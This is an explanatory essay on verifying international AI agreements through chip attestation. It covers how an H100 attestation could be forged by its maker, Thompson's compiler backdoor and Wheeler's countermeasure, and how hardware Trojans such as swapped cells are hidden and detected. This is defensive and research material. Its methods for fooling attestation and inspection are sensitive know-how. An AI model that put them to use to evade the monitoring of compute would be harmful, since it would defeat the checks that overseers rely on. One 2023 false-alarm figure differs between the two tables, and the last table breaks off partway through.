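# Whether a trust anchor made by one state's firms can satisfy its rivals

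## What a trust anchor is, and the argument against relying on a rival's

A trust anchor, also called a root of trust, is the chip, or part of a chip, whose reports about a computer other people must accept because nothing beneath it checks it. It produces attestations, which are signed reports of what hardware and software a machine is running. A remote customer can check an attestation before sending the machine anything private. Apple, for instance, runs AI models for its Private Cloud Compute service on GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) with this kind of protection, according to Nvidia, which designed the GPUs.

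Researchers who study international agreements on AI want to put the same device to a harder use. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how they train or deploy powerful AI. Each would want proof of what the other's data centres were running, but neither would hand over its own models and data to provide it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose that a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip do the work of a neutral inspector, because they think it extremely difficult to find an institution that all the major powers would trust with it. But the firms that design and manufacture these processors and install their cryptographic keys answer to governments. The state with legal power over such a firm is the maker state, and the rival that must depend on the processor is the relying state. The objection is that a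 relying state can never safely believe what a maker state's processor reports.

### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia's H100, an AI processor launched in 2022, shows why relying on a trust anchor means trusting its maker. Nvidia documents the anchor's design only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the design by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents.

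The factory burns a secret number, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each chip, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it. This private key makes signatures, which anyone can check with a matching public key. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. These steps give the maker its first chance to cheat. Anyone who kept a copy of the private key could imitate that GPU in software and sign anything in its name, and a firm that issues certificates can issue one for a GPU that does not exist.

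When the chip starts up, it first runs code stored permanently in its silicon. That code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's internal parts) before letting it run, that piece checks the one after it, and so on. This process is called secure boot. On some boards, a separate controller from Microchip, another American firm, also checks the earliest firmware. Secure boot blocks code that Nvidia has not signed, but it doesn't protect against bad code that Nvidia has signed. Every later check also depends on the permanent code, so a fault there could undermine them all.

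The chip also measures each component it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the component changes. It combines the firmware measurements with the fused secret to derive a second signing key, the attestation key, so altered firmware yields a different key. But the vendor also supplies whatever does the measuring. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that firmware under secure boot attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide that it is malicious.

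On request, the GPU then sends a report containing 64 measurement records and its firmware and driver versions, all signed with the attestation key. A backdoor in the circuit (any deliberately hidden means of access or control) could sign a clean set of records regardless of what the machine was running.

Last, the inspector's software checks the report. It verifies a chain of five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device, two intermediate ones, and a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. It uses an Nvidia online service to check whether any of them has been revoked. It then compares the 64 records with a list of approved values downloaded from a second Nvidia service. A dishonest vendor could add the fingerprint of backdoored firmware to that list, or revoke the certificate of an uncompromised chip.

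Every check ultimately depends on trusting the vendor. This is reasonable for commercial customers, who worry about the cloud operator with physical control of the machine. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that today's trusted execution environments, the protected zones in which such chips run private work, assume an honest manufacturer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) likewise lists trust in the vendor's key hierarchy among the drawbacks of Nvidia's scheme. But a relying state wants protection from the manufacturer itself. Usually there are two manufacturers to worry about, because the GPU depends on a protected central processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the inspector needs one report from an Intel chip and another from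 an Nvidia chip.

Outsiders can see little of this. Gu and colleagues could not settle which of two internal processors performs the attestation, because an Nvidia talk names one and Nvidia's patents name the other. They also scanned the chip's control registers with the protected mode switched on and found 1,042 fields that still returned non-zero values to the host. There is no public account of what most of these fields do. The findings give some idea of how much a suspicious government would have to accept without being able to check, though they are not evidence of a backdoor.

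### Who has a hand in the chip

Nvidia is only one of the firms involved. In its advice on a sovereign chip industry, the UK's Council for Science and Technology (CST) compares a chip designer to an architect and a chip manufacturer to a building firm, and the trades multiply from there. A typical high-end AI chip passes through roughly these hands:

| Stage | Typical firms | Home state | What a dishonest firm could do |
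|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Draw a hidden circuit into the plans |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States | Alter the circuit as the tools process the plans |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | Change the circuit during production |
| Memory | SK hynix, Micron | South Korea, United States | Copy or alter data held there |
| Packaging | TSMC and contractors | Mostly Taiwan | Swap one piece of silicon for another |
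| Start-up controller | Microchip | United States | Approve false firmware |
| Keys and firmware signing | Nvidia | United States | Copy device keys, or sign a backdoor |

The memory row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Gu and colleagues note that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the chip works on them, so a dishonest memory maker would be well placed to compromise them.

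One firm is enough to plant a backdoor in most of the attacks in the table, so spreading the work over several countries adds suspects. It would make the result safer if a backdoor needed several firms to cooperate, because no one government would control them all. Suppose five firms could each plant a backdoor alone, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of having done so. The chance that at least one had would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but the chance rises with every added firm that might have planted a backdoor alone. Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, in *Integrity at Every Link*, make the same point about the chip trade as a whole, where the number of untrusted parties creates opportunities for tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply it to treaties. For both sides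 to trust a data centre, each would need confidence that none of the firms along the chain, among them Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability.

Some suspects deserve more suspicion than others. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), the American standards agency NIST associates hardware Trojans, which are backdoors built into the circuit itself, with the early stages of design and manufacture. Every row of the table falls in the United States or in a place that relies on it for defence, so to Beijing the list looks close to a single adversary with many ways in. Washington has a milder form of the problem, because most of its own national champion's chips are made in Taiwanese factories. The Pentagon runs a Trusted Foundry Program for its most sensitive parts.

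### Spying, shutdown and false reports

"Backdoor" covers three different fears. Which of them a state has depends on whether it is the host, whose facility is being inspected, or the inspector.

A state that hosts a rival's chips in its data centres fears that they might leak model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or military data, or shut down on a signal from abroad. China's regulators had similar worries when they questioned Nvidia in 2025. An inspector's fear is false reports. If Chinese officials had to read attestations from Nvidia chips in an American data centre, they would worry that the chips reported a permitted workload while running a forbidden one. A treaty between rivals makes each state both host and inspector, so each would normally fear spying and sabotage by chips in its own data centres and false reports from chips in its rival's.

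*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) turns the two roles into design requirements for a monitoring device. The device must prevent the host from hiding significant amounts of information in the traffic that gets through, and prevent the inspector from extracting the host's secrets.

Spying requires sending data out and remote shutdown usually requires sending a command in, so a host can reduce both risks considerably by keeping the device off the network. Baker and colleagues observe that a monitoring device with no internet connection cannot easily send data home, and that nobody can easily send a command to many such devices at once. The protection is weaker where the scheme itself needs a connection. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their processors might block the AI chip from operating unless it receives a firmware update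 every few months, which would let whoever approves the updates stop the chip by withholding them. Their design keeps the self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor so that no one can trigger it remotely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see a related danger in the operating licences that some proposals would require chips to renew. One bloc could plant flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways.

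Isolation does not help the inspector, because a false report can leave through the official channel under a valid signature. Scale helps somewhat. Aarne and Petrie think that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, whereas getting around limits on AI development would take a large number, which is harder to hide.

### The argument in premises

Put formally, the case against relying on a rival's trust anchor runs:

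1. The maker of a trust anchor can plant a backdoor in it or misuse its keys.
2. The maker state can secretly make the firm do so.
3. No inspection available to the relying state can rule this out.
4. A relying state will accept only a trust anchor for which inspection does rule it out.

It follows that no state will accept a trust anchor from its rival's firms.

The H100 makes premise 1 hard to deny for current chips. One reply is to change the chips so that two rival states each supply a processor and the machine acts only when both agree, which prevents either maker from controlling the outcome. Another is to change only the keys. The vendor normally approves firmware, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and give that authority to the inspector. Premise 2 concerns law and government behavior, so the evidence on it comes from statutes and from what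 states have done.

One reason to accept premise 3 is that the microscopes and computers used to inspect a chip contain chips that would need inspecting too. One objection to it is that inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips. If the maker had planted many faults, they would probably find at least one, and a high enough chance of detection may be as good as ruling a backdoor out. Deterrence is compatible with premises 1 to 3 but challenges premise 4, because a government might accept the risk of a backdoor if its rival would face severe consequences for planting one. The arms-control standard of adequate verification also challenges premise 4, because it requires only that inspectors catch a significant violation in time to respond.

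The strength of these replies depends on which version of the argument they address. The strong version holds that relying on a rival's chip is impossible in principle. It needs premise 3 to be a limit on what anyone could ever know and premise 4 to be a demand for certainty. If both hold, no amount of money or inspection could make reliance possible. The moderate version holds that reliance is unacceptable in practice, because present inspection methods are too slow, too costly or too patchy for a modern AI chip, and governments facing these stakes will refuse. Better microscopes or a change in politics could defeat the moderate version.

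As it stands, the strong version would also rule out a government's own chips. No government can be certain of those, because foreign tools and factories are involved in making them, yet governments run their armed forces on them. A defender would have to explain why certainty is required only when the maker is a rival. The rival's motive may explain it, but then the argument is about how likely an attack is, which the moderate version already covers.

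### Who holds which view

Cankaya and colleagues go furthest in acting on the argument. They propose a gateway through which all of a data centre's traffic would pass, designed so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor (each side checks the other's electronics by tapping the light in the optical fibres). They say they chose this design because mutual trust in a single component is difficult to establish. They cite *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed countermeasures to hardware attacks and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. These attacks include malicious circuit blocks bought in from third parties and Trojans made by altering the chemical doping of transistors, and nobody can patch them once the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues hold a moderate version of the argument, since they allow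 that transparent designs and supply chains could establish mutual trust, and would welcome them as an extra layer of defence.

Ilhan and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from their own survey. They argue that if no single technique suffices, several together might, with neutral bodies carrying out the checks and the most critical chips checked most heavily. They intend this approach to work even between geopolitical competitors.

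Aarne and Petrie are the most confident that international trust could be built. They doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough, and prefer open-source ones. They think states could probably adapt an existing design for the processor's logic, then check it in an international review that required a reason for each design choice. The tamper-proof enclosure is harder to check that way, so they would have rival states design a new one together, which would make it hard to pass off a planted weakness as an ordinary decision. They concede that a sufficiently suspicious state may accept only a new design. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factory, and inspectors would image a random sample of finished devices in detail. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that anyone could compare an open design with scans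 of randomly chosen chips. All this is still a proposal, and its plausibility depends heavily on how well imaging works on real chips.

Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, but that extensive disclosure and hardware checks could "perhaps" address the problem of untrusted suppliers. They consider an untrusted designer harder to deal with than an untrusted factory, because the inspector must establish both that the chip matches its plans and that the plans contain no backdoor. This is partly why they favour separate monitoring devices that are simpler than an AI chip and that both sides can vet.

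Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) already called for security features that inspectors could read without trusting the chip's designer. It recommended open-source trust anchors as a useful step and left the full problem of supply-chain attacks to others. A year later, Scher and Thiergart wrote that it was still unclear what mutual confidence in a shared data centre's hardware would require. The precedents they found were open-source processors far slower than leading AI chips, and they thought closing the gap might take years of joint work.

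## The regress of tools that must themselves be trusted

Premise 3 holds that no inspection open to the relying state can rule out a backdoor. The most general argument for it began with software. In his Turing Award lecture in the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that leaves no trace in the source code a reviewer reads. He hid it in a compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs.

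### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, builds the attack in three stages. He starts with a student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material, which it also copies.

The next stage shows how a compiler can keep something that is no longer in its source. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. To add \v to the C compiler, which is itself written in C, Thompson first wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiled it. He then replaced the 11 with \v. The number is no longer in the source, but the compiler still works because the existing binary turns \v into 11 and puts that number into each new compiler binary it produces.

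The attack combines the two ideas:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler's source that reacts when the compiler is translating the Unix login program. It inserts a second password that only he has.
2. He adds more code that reacts when the compiler is translating its own source. It inserts both pieces of hidden code into the new binary.
3. He compiles this source once with a clean compiler and installs the result as the official version.
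4. He deletes both additions from the source.

From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler looks clean, but recompiling either one produces a backdoored binary. Thompson adds that he could have used any program that handles other programs, and that lower layers are harder to check. He thought a well-placed bug in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect".

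Thompson also tried the attack on colleagues. Wheeler (2009) reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson got another group at Bell Labs to use the corrupted compiler, and also corrupted their disassembler, which would have let them read the binary. Wheeler wrote that nobody ever detected the attack, but he has since corrected the story on the dissertation's companion page, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He explains there that a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, though Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what it was.

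Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was Karger and Schell's (1974) *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*. It reviewed the security of Multics, an operating system that the US Air Force was considering for classified work, and described a compiler backdoor that would survive a complete recompilation of the system. Karger and Schell thought the cost to a foreign agent would be nominal.

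Karger and Schell gave the background in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, which sold Multics, to hand over the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system itself. A corrupted compiler would have defeated that precaution. Karger and Schell also planted a simpler, harmless backdoor in the development system, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Their earlier report hinted at the backdoor, but nobody noticed it for about another year, until an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message.

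Even if a maker state publishes its source code, the relying state therefore still has to establish that the machine runs that code. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), the programmer Russ Cox published Thompson's original code with notes and remarked that almost nobody checks distributed binaries against their source, even for open systems such as Linux.

### Below the software

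Attestation has a similar weakness. If the maker has altered the first code that runs on a chip like the H100, that code could load backdoored firmware and use a stored hash of the clean firmware in place of the true hash. The report would then be identical to one from an unaltered chip running clean firmware, so it would pass all of an inspector's checks.

Wheeler describes the same trick in software, where a corrupted operating system shows the checker a clean copy of a program and runs a different one. His remedy is to switch the machine off and read its storage with other equipment. That could also work for firmware held in a separate memory chip. But the first code on a trust anchor is part of the silicon, so checking it independently means looking at the circuit.

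The tools that inspect circuits also run on chips. A microscope's software could erase a few transistors from an image, and a test machine could record a pass for a chip that failed. Design software is effectively a compiler, because it turns a written description of a circuit into the layout that the foundry manufactures. Gadi Evron (2009), replying to Wheeler on the Secure Coding mailing list, said that the problem can go up and down the chain of trust forever, until at some point "you take something on blind faith".

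A hidden fault in a microscope would be harder to create than Thompson's, though. His code only had to recognise familiar text. A microscope's would have to recognise one small patch of circuitry among billions of transistors, on a chip that engineers may not have designed when the microscope left the factory. Wheeler thinks attacks in which hardware corrupts the making of later hardware are much less likely than the software kind, partly for this reason and partly because easier hardware attacks exist. But he doesn't dismiss them, because an attacker can install many narrow triggers in case some fail. He considers chips the most plausible target, since engineers work with abstract descriptions and rarely examine the finished circuit.

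### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer, a Canadian programmer, proposed the method in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler developed, proved and tested it. It requires a second compiler that can compile the first one's source code, though the second may be slow and produce poor code.

Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A's maker says that A was compiled from s by a compiler also built from s, the method has three steps:

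1. Compile s with T. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile s again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

Writing compile(s, T) for the result of compiling s with T, the test is whether

compile(s, compile(s, T)) = A.

This works even though two different compilers almost never produce the same binary. A toy example shows why. Suppose A's whole source is two commands, "read" and "write". By A's rules these become 1 and 2 in machine code, and by T's rules they become 7 and 8. Let 9 stand for a Thompson backdoor that adds a 9 to any translation of A's source.

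| | Both clean | A backdoored, T clean | Same backdoor in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as delivered | 1 2 | 1 2 9 | 1 2 9 |
| A compiles its own source | 1 2 | 1 2 9 | 1 2 9 |
| T compiles A's source (stage 1) | 7 8 | 7 8 | 7 8 9 |
| Stage 1 compiles A's source (stage 2) | 1 2 | 1 2 | 1 2 9 |
| Does stage 2 equal A? | Yes | No | Yes, wrongly |

Stage 1 looks nothing like A because T generated it. But it does what A's source specifies, so it translates by A's rules, and its output should equal a clean A exactly. The second row shows that compiling A with itself can't reveal the backdoor, because the backdoor copies itself and the result always matches. In the last column, the attacker escapes detection only because both compilers contain the same backdoor. A different backdoor in T, such as a 6, would produce 1 2 6, which wouldn't match.

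Wheeler proved what a match means with an automated theorem prover and had a separate program check the proof. If stage 2 equals A, then A corresponds to s, meaning that A always behaves as s specifies when it runs on hardware that works correctly. The proof depends on these assumptions:

- T translates s accurately. T may contain bugs and even backdoors, so long as none of them affects this one job.
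- The source s, accurately compiled, gives a compiler that can accurately translate s.
- The computers that run the test, the program that compares the results and the process that obtained the copy of A do not interfere.

A match shows that reading the source is worthwhile, but not that A is harmless, because reviewers may have missed a backdoor that is visible in the source. It also gives no evidence about the processor on which A will later run.

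A second proof shows that an untampered compiler will always match if normal conditions hold, chiefly that the same input gives the same output every time. A mismatch means that some condition failed, possibly for an innocent reason. Wheeler's first trial, on a small C compiler called tcc, produced a mismatch, which he traced after much work to two mistakes by tcc's programmers. One made some instructions longer than necessary, and the other left whatever happened to be in memory in the two unused bytes at the end of a 12-byte number. Once he fixed both, the files matched exactly. He also ran the test on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and on a Lisp compiler that another researcher had backdoored. The test caught the backdoor, and the extra code plainly referred to a login program.

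### The counterpart for a chip

For a chip, the source is the design, written in a hardware description language, and the binary is the finished silicon. The design software and the foundry turn the design into silicon, and they need different checks.

The design software produces a layout file, so checking it is still a software problem. Wheeler suggests running the tool again and comparing the outputs, provided it gives the same output every time. If inspectors suspect the tool itself, they could rebuild it from source and apply his test to the compiler that built it. They could then confirm that the file sent to the foundry came from the design that both sides had reviewed. The main obstacle is access, because Cadence and Synopsys would have to give a rival state their source code, and Nvidia would have to give it the full design of the chip. Wheeler notes that contracts often forbid even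 a chip's own designers from seeing inside circuit blocks licensed from other firms, or the corrections that foundries make to the layout. Governments could override such contracts in a treaty, but the firms would be giving up some of their most valuable secrets.

Comparing the layout file with the silicon is harder. A computer can copy a binary perfectly, compare two copies in moments, and treat a single differing bit as a finding, but no two chips are identical. They have small defects, and every image adds errors, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to tolerate. An attacker can try to hide a change within that tolerance. Wheeler cites a hardware Trojan that needed as little as one gate (a basic switching element made of a few transistors). He suggests using electron microscopes and X-ray methods for the comparison, but how well these work on real chips is a question for experiment.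 Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its hardware description among the open research problems for verifying AI agreements.

Even a perfect comparison would cover only one chip. Once a compiler has passed Wheeler's test, anyone can use its hash to confirm that another copy is identical, but a chip that passes gives no such assurance about the next one off the line. Wheeler's method therefore makes the regress manageable for software. For chips, it removes doubts about the design tools if the firms cooperate, but the physical comparison remains unsolved.

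### What the regress proves

The regress argument is that every check uses a tool, the tool may be corrupt, and checking it takes another tool. So every chain of checks either continues forever or ends in something nobody has checked.

That much is correct, and diverse double-compiling doesn't escape the regress, since it assumes a compiler and a computer that behave properly during the test. Wheeler describes a match as closer to a legal proof than a mathematical one. But the strong version of the case against a rival's trust anchor holds only if every starting point is so doubtful that no amount of checking helps, and the regress gives no reason to believe that.

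Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes how the European defence company built its programming tools up from a 256-byte program that its engineers had audited. A person can read that much machine code in an afternoon, which nobody could do for a modern compiler. The program still runs on an unchecked processor, so this method reduces what must be taken on trust but doesn't eliminate it.

Independent checks matter more, because a deceiver facing three of them has to corrupt all three tools so that they give the same wrong answer, as in the last column of the table. Wheeler adds that the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack and keep it secret until then. The attacker would therefore have to corrupt every compiler the defender might plausibly use, and make each one hide the faults in all the others.

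Independent checks can be strong in combination even if none is beyond suspicion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a deceiver has a 20 per cent chance of having corrupted any given check. If the checks are independent, the chance of having corrupted all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Each extra check lowers that chance, whereas in the supply-chain calculation each extra firm that could plant a backdoor alone made one more likely.

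### One adversary behind every check

The sceptic's best reply is that the checks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a single government has corrupted all three, and that otherwise the 20 per cent odds apply to each separately. The chance that all three are corrupt is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or nearly 11 per cent. Adding seven more checks that the same government could corrupt would only lower this to about 10 per cent. When one adversary might corrupt every check, having at least one beyond its reach matters far more than the number of checks.

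Governments are well placed to be that adversary. Wheeler thinks a government could put hundreds of experts on such an attack for decades, well beyond what most companies and non-profits that maintain compilers could resist. A state with legal power over several suppliers wouldn't need to break in. The two leading makers of chip design software are both American, so China would gain little assurance against the United States by checking one company's products with the other's.

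Real toolchains also share more than their names suggest. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler designed as a clean starting point for building other software, ran Wheeler's test on three Linux distributions and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of his method by anyone else, but said it added only limited confidence. All three runs used versions of GCC, and the distributions shared the same kernel and many other components.

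Another well-known objection, that separately written programs can share errors, has less force here. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that they were studying accidental errors. Two teams may well misread the same difficult passage of a specification, but they won't both write the same self-copying backdoor by mistake. A relying state should worry instead about one enemy compromising both programs.

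That makes the reply weaker against a government than against an ordinary company. A relying state needs only a test its rival hasn't corrupted, even if some other government could corrupt it. The state could write its own small compiler and keep it secret. Since the test can run slowly, the state could use an old, simple processor, or repeat the test on processors from rival states. None of this requires a chip industry that matches the maker state's.

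Some evidence also doesn't pass through the suspect tools. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for AI agreements, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work. An engineer's report of helping to plant a backdoor is outside Thompson's regress, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are.

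To check the chip itself with its own tools, a state would need microscopes and imaging software that its rival did not help make, which is a far larger project than writing a small compiler. Disputes would also be harder to settle. If Chinese inspectors reported a mismatch in a compiler, American engineers could rerun the test on the same files and look at the bits that differed. But to find an extra circuit in a chip, the inspectors would have to grind away its layers, so the Americans could examine only the images.

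## Hidden circuits and what chip inspection has found

A hardware Trojan can enter a chip at any stage from the first draft of its design to the sealing of its package. The stage matters because inspectors usually check the finished chip against a layout file, a design or another chip that they believe to be clean. If the Trojan is already in that reference, the chip will match it.

### Where a Trojan can enter

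Design is the earliest stage at which someone can plant a Trojan in a chip. Chip firms buy many of their circuit blocks from other firms, and a Trojan inside one of those blocks becomes part of the official design. The chip firm's own engineers could also plant one. Either way, every chip made from that design will contain it.

Corrupted design software could add a Trojan much as Thompson's compiler added its backdoor, and anyone who reviewed only the engineers' written description would find nothing wrong.

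The foundry then receives the layout, which is made up largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as detecting whether two signals differ. Inactive filler cells occupy the gaps between them. Someone at the foundry could replace a filler cell with a working one, or swap one working cell for another. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one employee with access to the files could make such a swap alone, as could an outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry. A foundry that was itself the attacker could also alter the doping, the traces of other elements that give a transistor its electrical properties, without visibly changing the layout.

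In the last step, packaging, a dishonest firm could replace the finished silicon with another piece or add a second piece beside it. Inspectors would miss this if they examined only bare silicon at the foundry, so they would also need to sample packaged chips.

Besides enabling spying, shutdown and false reports, a Trojan can make a chip wear out early. It can also stay inactive until a rare event triggers it.

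The American government has the same worry about its own chips. On 25 August 2026 the National Security Agency released a catalogue of deliberate threats to custom chips and the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance. Rambus, an American firm that sells circuit blocks to chip designers, welcomed them as a framework for cases that the Pentagon's existing rules on trusted suppliers do not cover.

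### Taking a chip apart

To see individual cells without the help of a particle accelerator, inspectors have to destroy the chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in 2023, tried out a relatively quick way of doing it:

1. They exposed the cells. These lie beneath many layers of wiring, so the team turned the chip over, milled it down from the back and etched away the remaining silicon with a chemical.
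2. They photographed the cells with a scanning electron microscope. One chip took 4,225 separate pictures, which software stitched into a single image.
3. They lined the image up with the layout file. Pictures taken from behind are mirror images, and the stitching had bent them slightly out of shape, so the software had to correct for both.
4. They cut out each cell and compared it with the plan. Where the plan had filler, the software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots and reveal a working cell. It compared each working cell with another of the same type.

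This procedure checks the cells but not the wiring above them. To check the wiring, an inspector has to remove the layers one by one and image each. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip. They suggest saving time by sampling many identical chips, grinding each down to a different layer and imaging them all at once. Multi-beam microscopes could image each layer faster. These methods would use up more chips and require more of the expensive equipment.

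With a complete set of images, inspectors can trace the connections and reconstruct the circuit, a process called circuit extraction. They then compare the result with the design. Chip firms already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. Rerunning the design software, as Wheeler suggested, could replace part of this work. But Baker and colleagues note that modern design jobs use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once and may not give the same result twice.

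### Methods that spare the chip

A method that left chips intact could in principle check every chip before use. The table compares the main options, drawing largely on Dorschel and colleagues.

| Method | Resolution | Cost | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared imaging | Coarse | Low | Yes |
| X-ray tomography (a three-dimensional scan) | Fine | Very high, because it needs a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) | Yes, in theory |
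| Electron microscope, from the back | Fine enough to see single cells | High, with long hours of skilled work | No |
| Electron microscope, adjusted to show doping | Shows some differences between cells that otherwise look alike | Higher still, and hard to do across a whole chip | No |
| Electrical and functional tests | No image, only behaviour | Low | Yes |
| Side-channel measurement (power use or radio emissions) | No image, only physical traces | Low | Yes |

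The cheap tests are worth running on every chip, but a dormant Trojan can pass them. If a Trojan activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it, because there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possibilities. Side-channel measurement might detect the Trojan by the power it draws, but usually only if the inspector has a clean chip for comparison and can make the hidden circuit do something. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend electrical tests to complement physical inspection, not replace it.

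### Forty changes in four chips

Puschner and colleagues split into an attacking red team and an inspecting blue team. They used four chips that Thorben Moos, a red team member, had designed for his doctorate. The chips had features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres; smaller features mean a more advanced manufacturing process.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the team could not alter finished chips, so Moos changed the layout files instead, making ten changes per chip at random positions. Either way, the chip and the file differ at the altered spot. The blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

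| Chip | Cells examined | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It raised 517 false alarms (about one for every 6,600 cells), few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could cover a whole row.

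All three misses were swapped cells on the most advanced chip. The sample is too small to give a reliable detection rate, since finding three out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 per cent. But misses on the most advanced chip are bad news for AI hardware, because chips like the H100 have much smaller features than that chip's 28 nm.

AI chips are also far larger. The area examined on the 28 nm chip measured just under one square millimetre, and an H100 measures 814. At the speed of the 2023 test, one microscope would need a day or two per square millimetre, or about three and a half years to photograph the lowest layer of a single H100. Smaller features would probably slow it down further. Inspectors could divide the work among many microscopes, or image only the trust anchor, which occupies a small part of the chip. If they imaged only the anchor, they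 would still have to follow its connections into the rest of the chip, because a circuit elsewhere could bypass it.

Puschner called the results a cause for "cautious optimism". The team had used an ordinary electron microscope and expected a clean room, a microscope built for imaging chips and better software to help.

### Cells that look the same

Swapped cells might have been missed because the images were poor, which better equipment could fix, or because the two types of cell look alike from behind, which it could not. Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues went back to the published images to find out which explanation was right.

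For each type of cell they took 50 examples, lined up the vias and kept only those that appeared in most of the examples. This removed nearly all the dust and noise and left a clean template. They then compared every pair of templates that had the same width but did different jobs, since cells of different widths can't easily replace each other. The similarity score for a pair is

matching vias ÷ all vias in the two cells.

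If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. The 28 nm chip also had five pairs with identical patterns, while the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each and the 65 nm chip had none. Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites, meaning one cell outputs a 1 exactly when the other outputs a 0. Such pairs are especially useful to an attacker because swapping a cell for its opposite can turn a refusal into an approval.

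The team simulated such a swap in Ibex, an open-source processor core. Replacing two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor give every program its highest level of privilege. Software could then have bypassed secure boot and read stored keys, which would make a trust anchor worthless. The wiring did not change, and the swapped cells would have looked right under the microscope. An ordinary program would reveal this Trojan as soon as it did something the processor should have blocked. Dorschel and colleagues say a stealthier one with a trigger would need many more swaps.

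They also used the templates to build a better detector. It flags a cell if another cell type fits the image clearly better than the type named in the layout. A stray bright spot lowers the fit with every type about equally, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm. The detector found every swapped cell in the original test.

| Chip | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Pairs with identical patterns |
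|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
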